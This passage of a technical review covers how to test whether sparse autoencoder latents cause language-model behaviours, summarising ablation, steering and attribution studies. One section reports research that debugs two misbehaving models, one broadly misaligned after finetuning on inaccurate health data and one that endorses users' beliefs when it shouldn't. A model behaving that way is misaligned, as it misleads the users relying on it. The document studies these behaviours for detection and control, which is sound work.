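But an auxiliary loss of this form is another reconstruction loss, so it favours whatever accounts for most of the remaining error and can revive dead latents without making them relevant to the task. Selecting latents partly by gradient, as Olmo and colleagues do, at least links a latent's chance to learn to its effect on the output. In a combined loss, a rise in the number of dead latents as a task weight increases is a warning that the task loss may be turning directions away from the data, as in the one-latent example at λ = 2.

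## What would show that a feature causes the behaviour?

Evidence that a latent causes the behaviour ranges in strength from noticing that the latent is active to controlling the model with it. A low task loss doesn't show that any latent causes the behaviour.

| Evidence | What it supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The latent is active when the behaviour occurs | The SAE detects something that accompanies the behaviour | The model may not use it |
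| Its gradient score is high | A slight change in the latent would change the output | A large change may have a different effect |
| Removing it weakens the behaviour | The model relies on it for these prompts | The removal may damage the model in general |
| Adding it produces the behaviour | The direction can bring the behaviour about | The model may normally get there another way |
| Both effects hold on new prompts, with few side effects | The latent controls this behaviour in particular | An SAE from another seed may have no such latent |

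Most published tests of removing and adding features use ordinary SAEs. They reveal problems that task-oriented training would have to solve, but they rarely show whether it solves them.

### The right direction with no effect

A latent can have exactly the right decoder direction and still never fire. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) built a small network that compresses 32 known features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal then trained TopK SAEs on the network. For each of the 22 features, Bal found the latent with the closest decoder direction, presented the feature by itself 500 times, and counted how often the latent fired.

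In an SAE with four active latents, all 22 features had a match with a cosine of at least 0.90. Two of the matching latents never fired for their feature, despite cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998. In a poorer SAE with 13 active latents, 18 features had a match, and for three of them the latent never fired. (The abstract's figure of 77% comes from an earlier run and counts all 22 pairs, including those below 0.90.)

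The cause was pairs of features pointing in opposite directions. Suppose feature A points along (1, 0), feature B points along (−1, 0), and the SAE has one latent for that line. The latent's activation can't be negative, so it fires for A and stays at zero for B. But if the comparison ignores the sign of the cosine, the latent still scores as a perfect match for both.

Removing the latent doesn't change B, because the latent contributes nothing to it. But when Bal forced one of these latents to a negative value, the output for the feature that the latent had missed rose 310 times as much as the average change in the other outputs. The latent was excellent for steering towards the feature even though it was useless for detecting it, so researchers need to test a latent for the use they have in mind.

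Bal repeated the check on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 hand-written concepts. Only seven concepts had a latent with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those latents never fired. Seven cases are too few to estimate a rate.

SLIM's gradient term also allows latents that never fire on real text. Counting how often a latent fires on examples of the behaviour takes one pass through the encoder, so it makes sense to do this first.

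### Necessity, sufficiency and backups

A latent is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour by itself. Researchers test sufficiency either by keeping a set of latents and removing everything else, or by adding a latent on prompts where the behaviour doesn't normally occur. These two tests can give different answers.

A real cause can look unnecessary if the model has a backup. Suppose a latent adds 2 to an output, and a later attention head adds 1.8 only when the latent's contribution is missing. Removing the latent lowers the output from 2 to 1.8, so the latent seems to account for a tenth of the behaviour. Removing the backup alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output to 0. A researcher can uncover this by ablating latents in groups. They can also remove the latent while holding the later components at their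 original values, so that the backup can't respond and the output falls by the full 2.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, report what may be a joint effect of three latents in Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model. The texts that most activated these latents concerned philosophy of mind, disclaimers about being an AI, and wonder at the cosmos. Steering against any one of the latents left unrelated tasks, such as writing recipes, intact. Steering against all three sometimes produced texts that kept the layout of a recipe but replaced some of the content with meaningless codes. A strict detector found such codes in 7 of 72 outputs. It found none in 360 outputs from five other trios of latents, which were steered with a push of matching size.

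Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the model can do without any one of the three but not without all of them. Their evidence fits this but doesn't establish it:

- The combined push was almost twice as strong as each single push. When they doubled the push against one latent, the codes appeared in 1 of 90 outputs, and the confidence intervals for the two rates overlap.
- They subtracted a fixed amount at every token, not the latent's own contribution. This can push an activation well past the point where the latent is absent, into a region the model never uses.
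- The other trios did more damage of a different kind. Between 8% and 54% of their outputs were degenerate, for example because they repeated a word over and over, compared with 4% for the original three.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied latents that respond to a single word and its variants, because there is little doubt about what such latents stand for. They removed each latent's actual contribution, measured the change in the model's logit for that word, and compared it with the effect of removing a random latent of similar strength. Across seven combinations of model and SAE type, the single-word latents had a significantly larger effect in 178 of 208 layers.

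The effects were often small. In Gemma-2-2B with Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, the word's logit fell by an average of 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. If the other logits stay the same, a drop of 0.26 lowers the odds of the word by about 23%. A "necessary" latent here is one that contributes to the word, though the model may still be able to produce the word without it. The behaviour is also narrow. A latent of this kind fires mainly where its word has just appeared, so the test mostly measures how strongly the model expects the word to repeat.

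The result also depended on which SAE the team used. In Gemma-3-1B, the effect was significant in 9 of 26 layers with Gemma Scope and in 18 of 25 with another type of SAE. With Llama Scope SAEs, other parts of the activation usually made up for the removed latent. When Cho and colleagues read word predictions directly off the layer where they had removed the latent, the word stayed within twice its original rank in 96–98% of cases, compared with 62–71% for Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 models. The Llama Scope figures come from different language models, so the SAEs may not be the only reason for the gap.

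Whether a latent is necessary depends partly on the dictionary. Training with a task loss could gather a word's effect from several latents into one, which would raise that latent's ablation score even though the language model hadn't changed. Having a single latent to control may be useful, but the higher score isn't evidence that the SAE has found a mechanism that other SAEs missed.

### Comparing SAEs with known features

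In a real model, nobody can check a latent against the true features, but researchers can build a good substitute for a task they understand well. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for the two-name task in GPT-2 small. Three facts describe each prompt: the repeated name, the other name (which is the right answer), and which of the two comes first. For each possible value v of a fact, such as "the answer is Mary", they computed a direction from labelled prompts:

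u_v = (average activation on prompts with v) − (average activation on all prompts)

An activation is then roughly the overall average plus three of these directions, one per fact. To change the answer from Mary to Anna, a researcher subtracts the direction for Mary and adds the one for Anna. Makelov and colleagues compared such edits with the most direct intervention possible, swapping in the activation from a real prompt about Anna. GPT-2 predicted the same word after both interventions more than 80% of the time, at every point in the circuit they tested.

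They then gave SAEs two tests that don't require anyone to interpret the latents. The first deals with the reconstruction as a whole. To test sufficiency, they replaced the activation a with its reconstruction â. To test necessity, they took the reconstruction out and left only its average and the error:

a → average(â) + (a − â)

In the second test, which measures control, an algorithm picks at most k latents to remove or add to bring the activation as close as possible to the one from the changed prompt. It can pick different latents for every prompt, so an SAE isn't penalised for dividing the information in an unexpected way.

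SAEs trained only on prompts from the task did clearly worse than the labelled directions on the first test, and SAEs trained on general web text did worse still. On the second test, changing up to six latents in the task-trained SAEs could alter which name came first and, to a small extent, the answer. The web-text SAEs often needed 32 or more changes, and some edits replaced almost the entire activation.

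As a baseline, Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on the task with decoder directions frozen at random values. These gave about as much control as the general SAEs did, which makes the result for the general SAEs look even weaker. The ordinary task-trained SAEs did much better than both, so their learned directions were useful for editing.

#### Occlusion

One attention head uses both the answer name and the repeated name. Ablating either changes the difference between GPT-2's logits for the two names by about 0.5. Yet across a wide range of training settings, the SAEs learned latents for many of the answer names and few of the repeated ones. The directions for the answer names were slightly longer than those for the repeated names. When Makelov and colleagues shrank the answer-name directions inside the activations, the SAEs learned latents for more of the repeated names, and the number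 kept rising with further shrinking.

This is a real counterpart to the two-coordinate example, and a small difference in size was enough to produce it. It is also the best case for task-oriented training among these studies, because a loss based on causal effect would do little to favour one name over the other. Makelov and colleagues didn't train an SAE with such a loss, so the prediction remains untested on this head.

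#### Over-splitting

The order of the names has only two values, but the SAEs often spread it over ten or more latents. Each latent was active on a small group of prompts with nothing obvious in common. SAEs trained with other seeds and other samples of the data split it more similarly than chance would explain, so the splits aren't just noise. In a simulation with two clusters of activations, an SAE with many latents could reach a lower loss than an ideal SAE with one latent per cluster.

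Ablating a single latent is misleading when the autoencoder has split a feature across too many latents (over-splitting). If ten latents share a feature and each covers a tenth of the prompts, removing one lowers the feature's average effect by only a tenth. A label loss could combine them into one latent, but a researcher would still have to check that the new latent controls the output as well as the ten did together.

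These results come from one task and one small model, and the team didn't tune their SAEs thoroughly. The labelled directions also reflect the researchers' own description of the task, so an SAE that describes the same computation in a different but equally valid way could score badly on the parts of the study that match latents to the three facts.

### Removing a cue from a classifier

Few behaviours have a mechanism as well understood as the two-name task's, but SHIFT, a procedure from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, needs only a classifier that relies on a cue it should ignore. Suppose someone trains a classifier on a language model's activations to tell professors' biographies from nurses', but every professor in the training set is a man and every nurse a woman. The classifier may learn gender instead of profession. A person then inspects the latents and ablates those that seem irrelevant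 to profession. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, a classifier that uses only gender gets half the answers right. If accuracy rises well above 50% after the ablation, the ablated latents carried the cue, and the information about profession survived.

In a later version, a language model picks the latents, so the procedure can score and compare SAEs automatically. The score is useful because latents are chosen by their apparent meaning but scored by their effect. An SAE will score badly if its latents appear to represent gender but ablating them doesn't remove gender's influence.

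SHIFT is limited as evidence about behaviour because its classifier is added to the language model. It measures which information the classifier uses from the activations, not what the model itself uses when it generates text. A poor score can also result from the judge choosing the wrong latents. For a task-oriented SAE, the test is informative only if training didn't use the cue's label. An SAE trained to put gender in one latent would do well on a gender version of SHIFT, but that result would reveal little about how it handles an unlabelled cue. Karvonen's SAEs were not trained with the cue's label, and his output loss made the ReLU versions worse at this kind of test.

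### One latent, several effects

Most steering tests add a latent at one strength and check whether the output fits the latent's label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen varied the strength of the Qwen latent for AI disclaimers and asked the model questions such as "Are you sentient?"

| Amount added | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

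Adding more of the latent made disclaimers disappear, which shouldn't have happened if the latent stood for disclaimers. At +500, Qwen instead began to describe itself as deep in contemplation. Someone who had tested only negative values would have seen disclaimers fall as expected and accepted the label.

Much of the text at +500 was poor, though. Only 12 of 96 replies passed a check for repeated phrases and varied wording, compared with 89 without steering. A standard detector, which looks for very short replies and for words or characters repeated in a row, flagged none of them. The result was cleaner in Gemma-2-2B, where steering against a similar latent cut disclaimers from 97% to 61% and raised the share of replies written in a collective "we" from 6% to 100%, while 89% of the replies passed the check. A screen of the 50 top-ranked Qwen latents found no other coherent switch, but in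 many cases the text was already incoherent at the strengths where a switch might have appeared.

A latent's effect can also change from one prompt to the next. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent on up to 64 prompts and compared the resulting changes in Gemma-2-2B's logits. If Δᵢ is the list of changes on prompt i, the average cosine between pairs,

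C = average of cos(Δᵢ, Δⱼ) over all pairs i ≠ j

is 1 when the latent always moves the output in the same direction.

Suppose a latent helps the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt. Removing it lowers the logit for "apple" by 1 on one prompt and the logit for "car" by 1 on another. If the vocabulary contains only these two words, the changes are (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and their cosine is 0. The latent helps the model copy on both prompts, but removing it changes the logits in a different direction each time.

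Hoang and colleagues studied latents that are active in almost every example of four tasks: copying, matching words to labels, applying made-up rules, and translation. Of 239 cases, only 3 had one consistent direction, 74 were diffuse, and 159 fitted none of the patterns the team tested for. Latents tied to facts about cities were more orderly, with effects confined to a few dimensions in 14–36% of cases, depending on the type of SAE. Still, only 25 of 10,632 had one consistent direction. All the results come from one layer of one model.

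Some gradient losses use one direction per behaviour. SLIM, for example, averages the gradient over 5,000 pairs of molecules, which makes sense if raising a molecule's weight requires a similar change each time. For copying, the gradients on different prompts raise different words, so their average may not represent the operation. A loss that uses each prompt's own gradient avoids this problem. The evaluation also has to check whether the right word changes on each prompt.

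### Circular evaluation

An SAE trained to match gradients will probably score well on gradient attribution, whether or not its latents control anything. Gradient attribution is a first-order approximation, so it can be wrong for large changes, and matching the gradient more closely doesn't correct this. Researchers have to make a change of the size they intend to use and run the later layers to find such errors.

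Every task loss has a score that it improves almost by definition:

| Training loss | Score that follows from training | More independent test |
|---|---|---|
| Output divergence | Divergence on similar text | Effects of ablating or steering with single latents |
| Contrastive | Separation between the two groups' codes | Change in the model's output after ablation |
| Label | How often the right latent is the strongest | Swaps that change the model's answer |
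| Gradient alignment | Gradient scores, or cosine with the gradient | Full removal and large additions |

A good score in the middle column is little evidence that a feature causes the behaviour, but the score is still worth reporting because a bad one means the training didn't work.

The second safeguard is to test on new prompts. A study needs three separate sets of prompts: one to train the SAE, one to choose the latents and steering strength, and one for the final result. The second set is easy to forget, but reusing its prompts for the final result can make latents appear to have an effect when they have none. Suppose 1,000 latents have no influence on a behaviour, and each measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best-scoring latent will appear to change the behaviour by about 3.2 points on average, but its expected measured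 effect on new prompts is zero.

The final prompts should also cover topics that the training prompts didn't, rather than only changing the wording. Otherwise, a latent for the topic could be mistaken for one that controls the behaviour.

The third safeguard is a measure of behaviour that wasn't used in training. If the classifier that supplied an SAE's training labels also grades its steering, the classifier's mistakes can go unnoticed, as with CLIP's scores. Using a different classifier helps, although two classifiers trained on similar data can make the same mistakes. For tasks with a checkable answer, such as which name the model writes, researchers can check the answer directly.

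### Controls that make a comparison fair

Replacing an activation with its reconstruction already changes the output, so the effect of removing a latent should be measured against the full reconstruction. If accuracy falls 10 points with the full reconstruction and 12 points with the latent removed, the latent accounts for only 2 points. Hoang and colleagues avoided this problem in their accuracy tests by adding the original reconstruction error back after each ablation, so that only the chosen latents changed.

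For steering, the simplest control is a random vector of the same length. It detects effects that any disturbance would cause, such as the 18-point gain that a random vector gave SLIM's Mistral model. However, a gradient-trained latent can easily beat this control while being far from the best choice. In d dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√d with the gradient, which is about 1/48 for Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activations. To first order, a vector along the gradient therefore has about 48 times the effect of a random one.

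Other latents make a harder control because they also point in directions the model uses. Hoang and colleagues compared each chosen set with 20 sets of equal size, matched for how often and how strongly their latents fire. On the word-matching task, removing the nine chosen latents from a TopK SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing the matched sets left it at 93.6% on average. The chosen latents did more damage in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, although the gap was sometimes small. For copying with a ReLU SAE, accuracy was 95.7% with the chosen latents removed and 98.3% with the matched sets removed. This is strong evidence that the sets matter as groups, but it doesn't show that every latent in them matters.

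Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested 50 random directions that changed the activation's length and angle about as much as their three latents did together. The meaningless codes appeared in 6 of 2,400 outputs with the random directions, compared with 7 of 72 with the latents. The random directions still damaged the output, cutting the variety of wording by about a third. The comparison shows that the direction affects the kind of damage, but the three latents may simply have disturbed the output more, since activation changes of equal length can disturb it by different amounts.

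Matching the shift in the output, as Kaneko and colleagues did, tests how much a direction changes the target behaviour for a given overall change in the output, whereas matching vector length tests whether the direction is unusually powerful. Suppose vectors A and B have the same length. A raises the target behaviour by 20 points and shifts the output distribution by a KL divergence of 0.5, while B raises it by 8 points with a divergence of 0.05. For small changes, the behaviour grows in proportion to the vector's length and the divergence with its square, so making B about 3.2 times longer brings its divergence to 0.5 and its effect to about 25 points. B is therefore more precise than A, even though A has the larger effect at equal length. To support a claim that steering has few side effects, researchers need to match the output shift and also check unrelated tasks directly, because KL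 divergence doesn't distinguish a harmless change of wording from a wrong answer.

Repeated samples from the same prompts can also make a result look more certain than it is. The 72 outputs with the three Qwen latents came from only six prompts, and four of the seven failures were attempts at the same tomato soup recipe. More samples from those prompts would give a better estimate of the failure rate on them, but not on new tasks.

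Testing one SAE on thousands of prompts gives a precise result for that SAE only. To attribute an improvement to the task-oriented loss, researchers have to train several SAEs with it and several without, on the same data and with the same number of active latents. They also have to repeat the selection of latents for each SAE, because a latent in one may have no counterpart in another. If the loss made no difference, one task-oriented SAE would still beat one ordinary SAE half the time, but the chance that five task-oriented SAEs would all beat five ordinary ones would be 1 in 252.

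## Does shaping the dictionary beat selecting features from an ordinary one?

A researcher who wants latents that control a behaviour can take an ordinary SAE and rank its latents by their effect on the output, without training one with a new loss. They can also retrain the SAE with the usual loss on more relevant text, or skip the SAE and compute a steering direction from labelled examples. A task-oriented loss has to beat these simpler methods, not just an ordinary SAE whose latents nobody selected carefully.

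### Ranking latents by their effect on the output

GradSAE, the method from *Beyond Input Activations*, ranks latents by activation times gradient, averaged over the input tokens. The main test used questions from SQuAD, a reading test where each answer appears in a short passage, and kept only those that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly. The table gives the share of answers that stayed exactly right after the top-ranked latents were masked on every token.

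| Latents masked | Ranked by strength alone | Ranked by GradSAE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |

Masking the 10 lowest-ranked latents left 98.1% of the answers unchanged, so a few latents account for most of the effect on the answers, and the gradient is a much better way to find them.

Steering with the same latents was far less successful. The team replaced the top latents for one question with those for another question about the same passage, to try to make Gemma answer the second question instead. This worked in at most 8.0% of cases, compared with 4.6% when they ranked latents by strength. GradSAE also ranks latents separately for each question, so a high-ranked latent may matter for one answer without controlling any general behaviour.

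At OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, looked for latents behind behaviours that recur across many prompts. They score latent i at each token of the prompt by

δᵢ = −(g · dᵢ)((a − ā) · dᵢ)

where a is the activation, ā is its average over a large set of prompts, dᵢ is the decoder direction, and g is the gradient of the model's loss on a given completion. The score estimates how much less likely the completion would become if the component along dᵢ returned to its average value.

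They compute this score for two completions of the same prompt, one with the unwanted behaviour and one without, and take the difference. Suppose the value along a direction is 2 above its average, and the loss on the bad completion falls by 0.2 for each unit along that direction. The score is then 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. If the loss on the good completion falls by only 0.05 per unit, the score there is 0.1 and the difference is 0.3. A direction that lowers the loss on both completions by the same amount, perhaps because it keeps the text grammatical, gets a difference of zero.

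They tried the method on two misbehaving models. One had become broadly misaligned after finetuning on inaccurate health information, and the other sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. They used 35 pairs of completions for the first model and 148 for the second to pick the top 100 latents, then steered with each latent in turn and had GPT-5 grade the results. For both models, this set contained more latents that could increase or reduce the behaviour than the set of 100 whose activations differed most between the misbehaving model and a well-behaved one.

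This is good evidence for ranking latents by attribution, because steering is a separate test from the gradient and the behaviours were chosen before the latents. But both methods selected latents from the same ordinary SAE, so the comparison doesn't show whether a task-oriented SAE would have contained better ones.

### When the concept is fixed in advance

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler ways of steering. The researchers took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, and tried to make the models include each concept in their answers to ordinary instructions. The concepts came from existing labels for Gemma Scope latents, so each already had an SAE latent that supposedly represented it.

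A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The steering score is their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The score is zero if any rating is zero, so a method can't score well if its outputs repeat the concept but ignore the question. For each steering method, half of the instructions were used to choose a strength for each concept, and the other half were used to compute the final score.

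| Method | Detection (ROC AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference of means is the average activation on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it. It needs only 144 labelled examples per concept and no training, yet it steered better than the SAE latents. Choosing the latent that best detected the concept greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse.

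The probe's results show the same gap between detection and control, and a small example suggests why. Suppose an activation is (s + n, n), where s is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and n is unrelated variation. A probe can recover s exactly by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, which gives the direction (1, −1). The difference between the mean activations with and without the concept is (1, 0), because n averages out. Adding the probe's direction therefore raises the concept but also lowers the second coordinate, which doesn't depend on the concept. An SAE can have the same problem if its label loss trains only the encoder.

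ReFT-r1 is the closest of these methods to a task-oriented SAE. For each concept, it learns one direction w, whose strength on an activation h is ReLU(h · w). During training, the method adds w to the activations, scaled by the average of the k highest strengths in the passage. It adjusts w to raise the probability of example answers that contain the concept, with a penalty on the strengths outside the top k. This amounts to a one-latent dictionary with a predictive loss and a sparsity penalty, but no reconstruction loss.

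It scored more than twice as high as the difference of means, which had access to the same labelled examples. Training through the model's output seems to help, but it isn't enough by itself. Another method in *AxBench* learned a vector only by making the example answers more likely, and it had the lowest steering score, 0.026. Wu and colleagues suggest that learning detection and steering together may be what matters, but the two methods also differ in how they scale the vector.

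The gap between ReFT-r1 and the SAE isn't a fair measure of what a task loss adds to a dictionary, because ReFT-r1 learned from labelled examples of each concept and didn't have to reconstruct anything. The SAE also depended on automatic labels, which Wu and colleagues say tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts, so a latent might steer well towards something other than its label.

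### Better latents, or easier concepts?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, used the same steering score to test which SAE latents steer well. They trained 90 SAEs with about 16,000 latents each, across three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they picked 100 random latents, used the latents' automatic descriptions as the concepts, and steered with each latent.

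When two SAEs were compared, the one with more interpretable latents was also better for steering about 65% of the time. Interpretability here means how well a language model can predict, from a latent's description, which passages activate it. The 65% corresponds to a Kendall's τ of 0.298, where τ is the share of SAE pairs that the interpretability and steering scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The relationship was clearest in the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active latents (τ = 0.54), and there was no clear relationship at 320 or more active latents.

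They then tried two ways of selecting latents. The first is the output score, which Arad and colleagues introduced in 2025. Like Olmo and colleagues' steering test, it favours latents that act directly on the next word. It finds the words that a latent should promote, then amplifies the latent and measures the change in

P = (1 − r/V) p

where r is the best rank among those words, p is their highest probability and V is the size of the vocabulary. If amplifying a latent moves its best word from rank 5,000 out of 50,000 and a probability of 0.0001 to rank 1 and a probability of 0.3, the score is about 0.3.

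The second rule, which Wang and colleagues propose, looks only at the model's most likely next word. If amplifying a latent changes that word's probability from p to p′, the score is

Δ = log p − log p′

and they keep latents with extreme values in either direction. A change from 0.2 to 0.6 gives −1.1. The rule ignores which word is most likely, so it finds latents with a strong effect without checking that the effect fits their labels.

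| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper reports that the new rule improves steering by 52.52% over the output score, but the table implies gains of 41%, 37% and 13%. The published figure is in percentage points, since it matches the difference between the two methods' average gains over no selection, which are 127.6% for the new rule and 75.1% for the output score. The new rule did worse than the output score in 3 of the 15 combinations of model and SAE design.

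Both rules also raise the average by leaving out concepts, which is a more basic problem. Suppose 20 of an SAE's 100 latents have a steering score of 0.6 and the other 80 have a score of 0.02. The average is 0.136, close to the real figure for Gemma-2-2B. A perfect selection rule would raise the average to 0.6 by keeping only the 20, without improving steering for any of the other 80 concepts. Wang and colleagues also try several sets of top-ranked latents for each SAE and keep the set that steers best, which could inflate the new rule's score further.

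These results are useful to someone who wants to know which of an SAE's latents have any effect. They are of little use for task-oriented training, where the behaviour is fixed and the question is whether any latent controls it. After selection by the new rule, Kendall's τ between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so a clear description is not a good reason to expect a latent to be useful for control.

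### The reply to AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that Wu and colleagues underestimated SAEs because the latents had poor labels. They relabel the latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag each post with its topics:

1. For each post, they measure the share of tokens on which a latent is active, and predict that a tag applies if the share exceeds a threshold.
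2. They score every pair of latent and tag by how well these predictions match the users' tags.
3. They drop tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with a very low output score.
4. They keep the 50 best remaining pairs and steer with each latent towards its new label.

On Gemma-2-9B, pairs from several of the sites matched the steering scores of LoRA, a finetuning method that trains small additions to the model's weights and scored about 0.6 in *AxBench*. Prompting still scored higher. Removing the output score from the procedure made only a modest difference, so most of the improvement came from matching latents to tags, which supports the complaint about labels. One of the two layers was not used to develop the method.

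One output with a good score came from turning up a latent for alcohol. The model correctly answered that "good evening" in French is "Bonsoir", then advised the user to drink responsibly. The response got 2 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. The judge isn't always reliable, though. It gave 0 for the concept when a latent for ornithology produced a biography of Walt Disney as a "mousey-looking bird" who grew up among finches and sparrows.

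But the comparison with LoRA uses different concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen keep the 50 pairs that match best, while Wu and colleagues tested a random sample of labels. The new labels, such as "dinosaur" and "baseball", are simpler, and prompting also scored higher on them. The LoRA figure comes from *AxBench*, and Jørgensen and Hansen don't report LoRA or the difference of means on the new concepts. A difference of means for "dinosaur" might do much better than 0.239. Testing the title's claim that SAEs can outperform simple baselines therefore still requires steering towards the same concepts with every method.

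The two papers also disagree about how the original test set the steering strength. Jørgensen and Hansen say it used one strength for all features, whereas Wu and colleagues say they chose the strength separately for each concept. If Wu and colleagues are right, the choice of strength can't explain much of the gap. Even with the new procedure, Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well using Llama Scope SAEs.

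### Good detectors that don't give control

Qwen3.6-27B sometimes makes up facts about people or places it doesn't know. Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* tested an SAE latent on this problem. The best single latent separated known from unknown names with a ROC AUC of 0.814, compared with 0.859 for a difference of means and 0.887 for a probe.

Vicentino describes the latent and the probe as statistically indistinguishable because their 95% intervals overlap (0.731–0.898 and 0.823–0.941). The overlap is weak evidence that they are equally good, because with intervals this wide the probe could still be better. As Vicentino says, the SAE's contribution is that the latent is easier to interpret.

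Steering with this latent did not change when the model declined to answer. Ablating the top 200 latents together did, and the effect was 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than for random sets of latents. But the ablation made the model invent more, which is the opposite of what a user would want. On known names, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and correct ones fell from 8% to 0%. This problem was visible only in the answers themselves, not in the comparison with random sets.

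Like contrastive training, selecting latents by their activation can pick out latents that respond to words associated with a behaviour rather than to the behaviour itself. The team that used a stylised model to show how sparsity suppresses spread-out variation also tested latents that were more active on reasoning than on other text. Across 22 configurations of model, layer and dataset, 45–90% of these latents became active when the team inserted just a few associated tokens into text without reasoning. For the remaining latents, the team used a language model to find other text without reasoning that activated them and paraphrases of the original reasoning that didn't.

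### What selection can't supply

Selection can only find directions that the dictionary contains. Suppose a behaviour depends on one direction, and the best latent's decoder direction has a cosine of c with it. Steering with that latent moves the activation √(1 − c²)/c units perpendicular to the right direction for every unit along it. That is about 0.5 units when c = 0.9 and 3.2 units when c = 0.3. A better ranking rule can't reduce these side effects if the dictionary has no closer latent.

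Researchers can get around part of this by combining latents. They choose a small set S by attribution and learn a steering vector

v = Σ wᵢdᵢ, for i in S

on labelled examples, while the dictionary stays fixed. With 20 latents, this means learning 20 weights instead of the 2,304 numbers in a free vector for Gemma-2-2B, so it needs less data and each weight belongs to a latent that someone can inspect. If the useful direction lies mostly outside the space that these latents span, though, the vector can't reach it.

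Another option is to keep the ordinary loss and train the SAE on text from the relevant domain. If a feature appears on one token in 10,000 of general text but one in 100 of medical text, its share of the average reconstruction error rises a hundredfold. Jørgensen and Hansen suspect that frequency matters, and suggest that their minimum of 50 posts per tag may help by removing topics too rare for the SAE to have learned.

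Changing the training data helps an SAE learn rare features more reliably than small ones. In the two-coordinate example, where the activation is (3, 0.5), dropping the first coordinate still adds 36 times as much squared error as dropping the second, however often the example appears. The exception is when the large coordinate hardly varies within the domain. If it is always 3, the decoder's offset b can supply it, which leaves the SAE's one active latent free to represent the small coordinate. Training on domain data could therefore get the SAE to learn a small feature without a task loss, but only if the larger features are nearly constant in that domain.

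### A matched comparison

None of the closest comparisons between trained and selected directions holds everything else equal. Zhang and colleagues' test of SLIM may not have matched the sparsity penalty, and Kaneko and colleagues' steering test did not match the number of passes over the training text. Zehavi and colleagues applied the same selection rule to ordinary and contrastive SAEs, but the rule selected features by activation, and the ordinary SAE might have done better with attribution.

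A fair experiment would match the data, sparsity and compute, and give every dictionary an equally good selection procedure:

1. **Behaviours.** Choose them before training any SAE, and include some that are rare or that depend on small features. Keep every behaviour in the final average, even if no latent controls it.
2. **Dictionaries.** Train ordinary and task-oriented SAEs of the same design and size, on the same text and with the same number of active latents. Use at least five random seeds for each. Train a second group of ordinary SAEs for longer, until they have used as much compute as the task-oriented ones, and a group of task-oriented SAEs with shuffled labels.
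3. **Selection.** Shortlist 100 latents from every SAE by attribution, steer with each on a validation set, and keep the best one and the best ten. Give each method the same total number of labelled examples, whether it uses them for training or selection.
4. **Directions without an SAE.** Fit a difference of means, a probe and a ReFT-r1 direction to the same examples.
5. **Final test.** Remove and add the chosen latents on prompts about new topics. Match the overall shift in the output, and check unrelated tasks.

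The experiment should also run a weaker selection rule on both kinds of SAE, because the benefit of training may depend on how well researchers select. Suppose the percentage of successful interventions came out like this (the numbers are invented):

| Training | Selected by activation | Selected by attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 18 |
| Task-oriented | 19 | 20 |

The new loss appears to add 9 points when latents are selected by activation, but it adds only 2 when they are selected by attribution, because the ordinary SAE already had nearly equivalent latents that the weaker activation rule missed. If the bottom-right figure were 35 instead, training with the new loss would have produced latents that selection alone couldn't find. The first column would be the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to distinguish them.

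A comparison with ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction, would test whether the dictionary is needed to control the behaviour. If that direction worked as well as the best task-oriented latents, the remaining reason to train the SAE would be to explain the behaviour in terms of other features.

### Cost, reuse and unexpected features

Selecting latents takes little compute because attribution scores every latent at once. Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically use an SAE with 2 million latents. Measuring each latent's effect directly on 148 pairs of completions would take about 592 million runs of the model. Attribution takes 296 forward and backward passes, plus dot products with the decoder directions. Only the 100 shortlisted latents then need a steering test.

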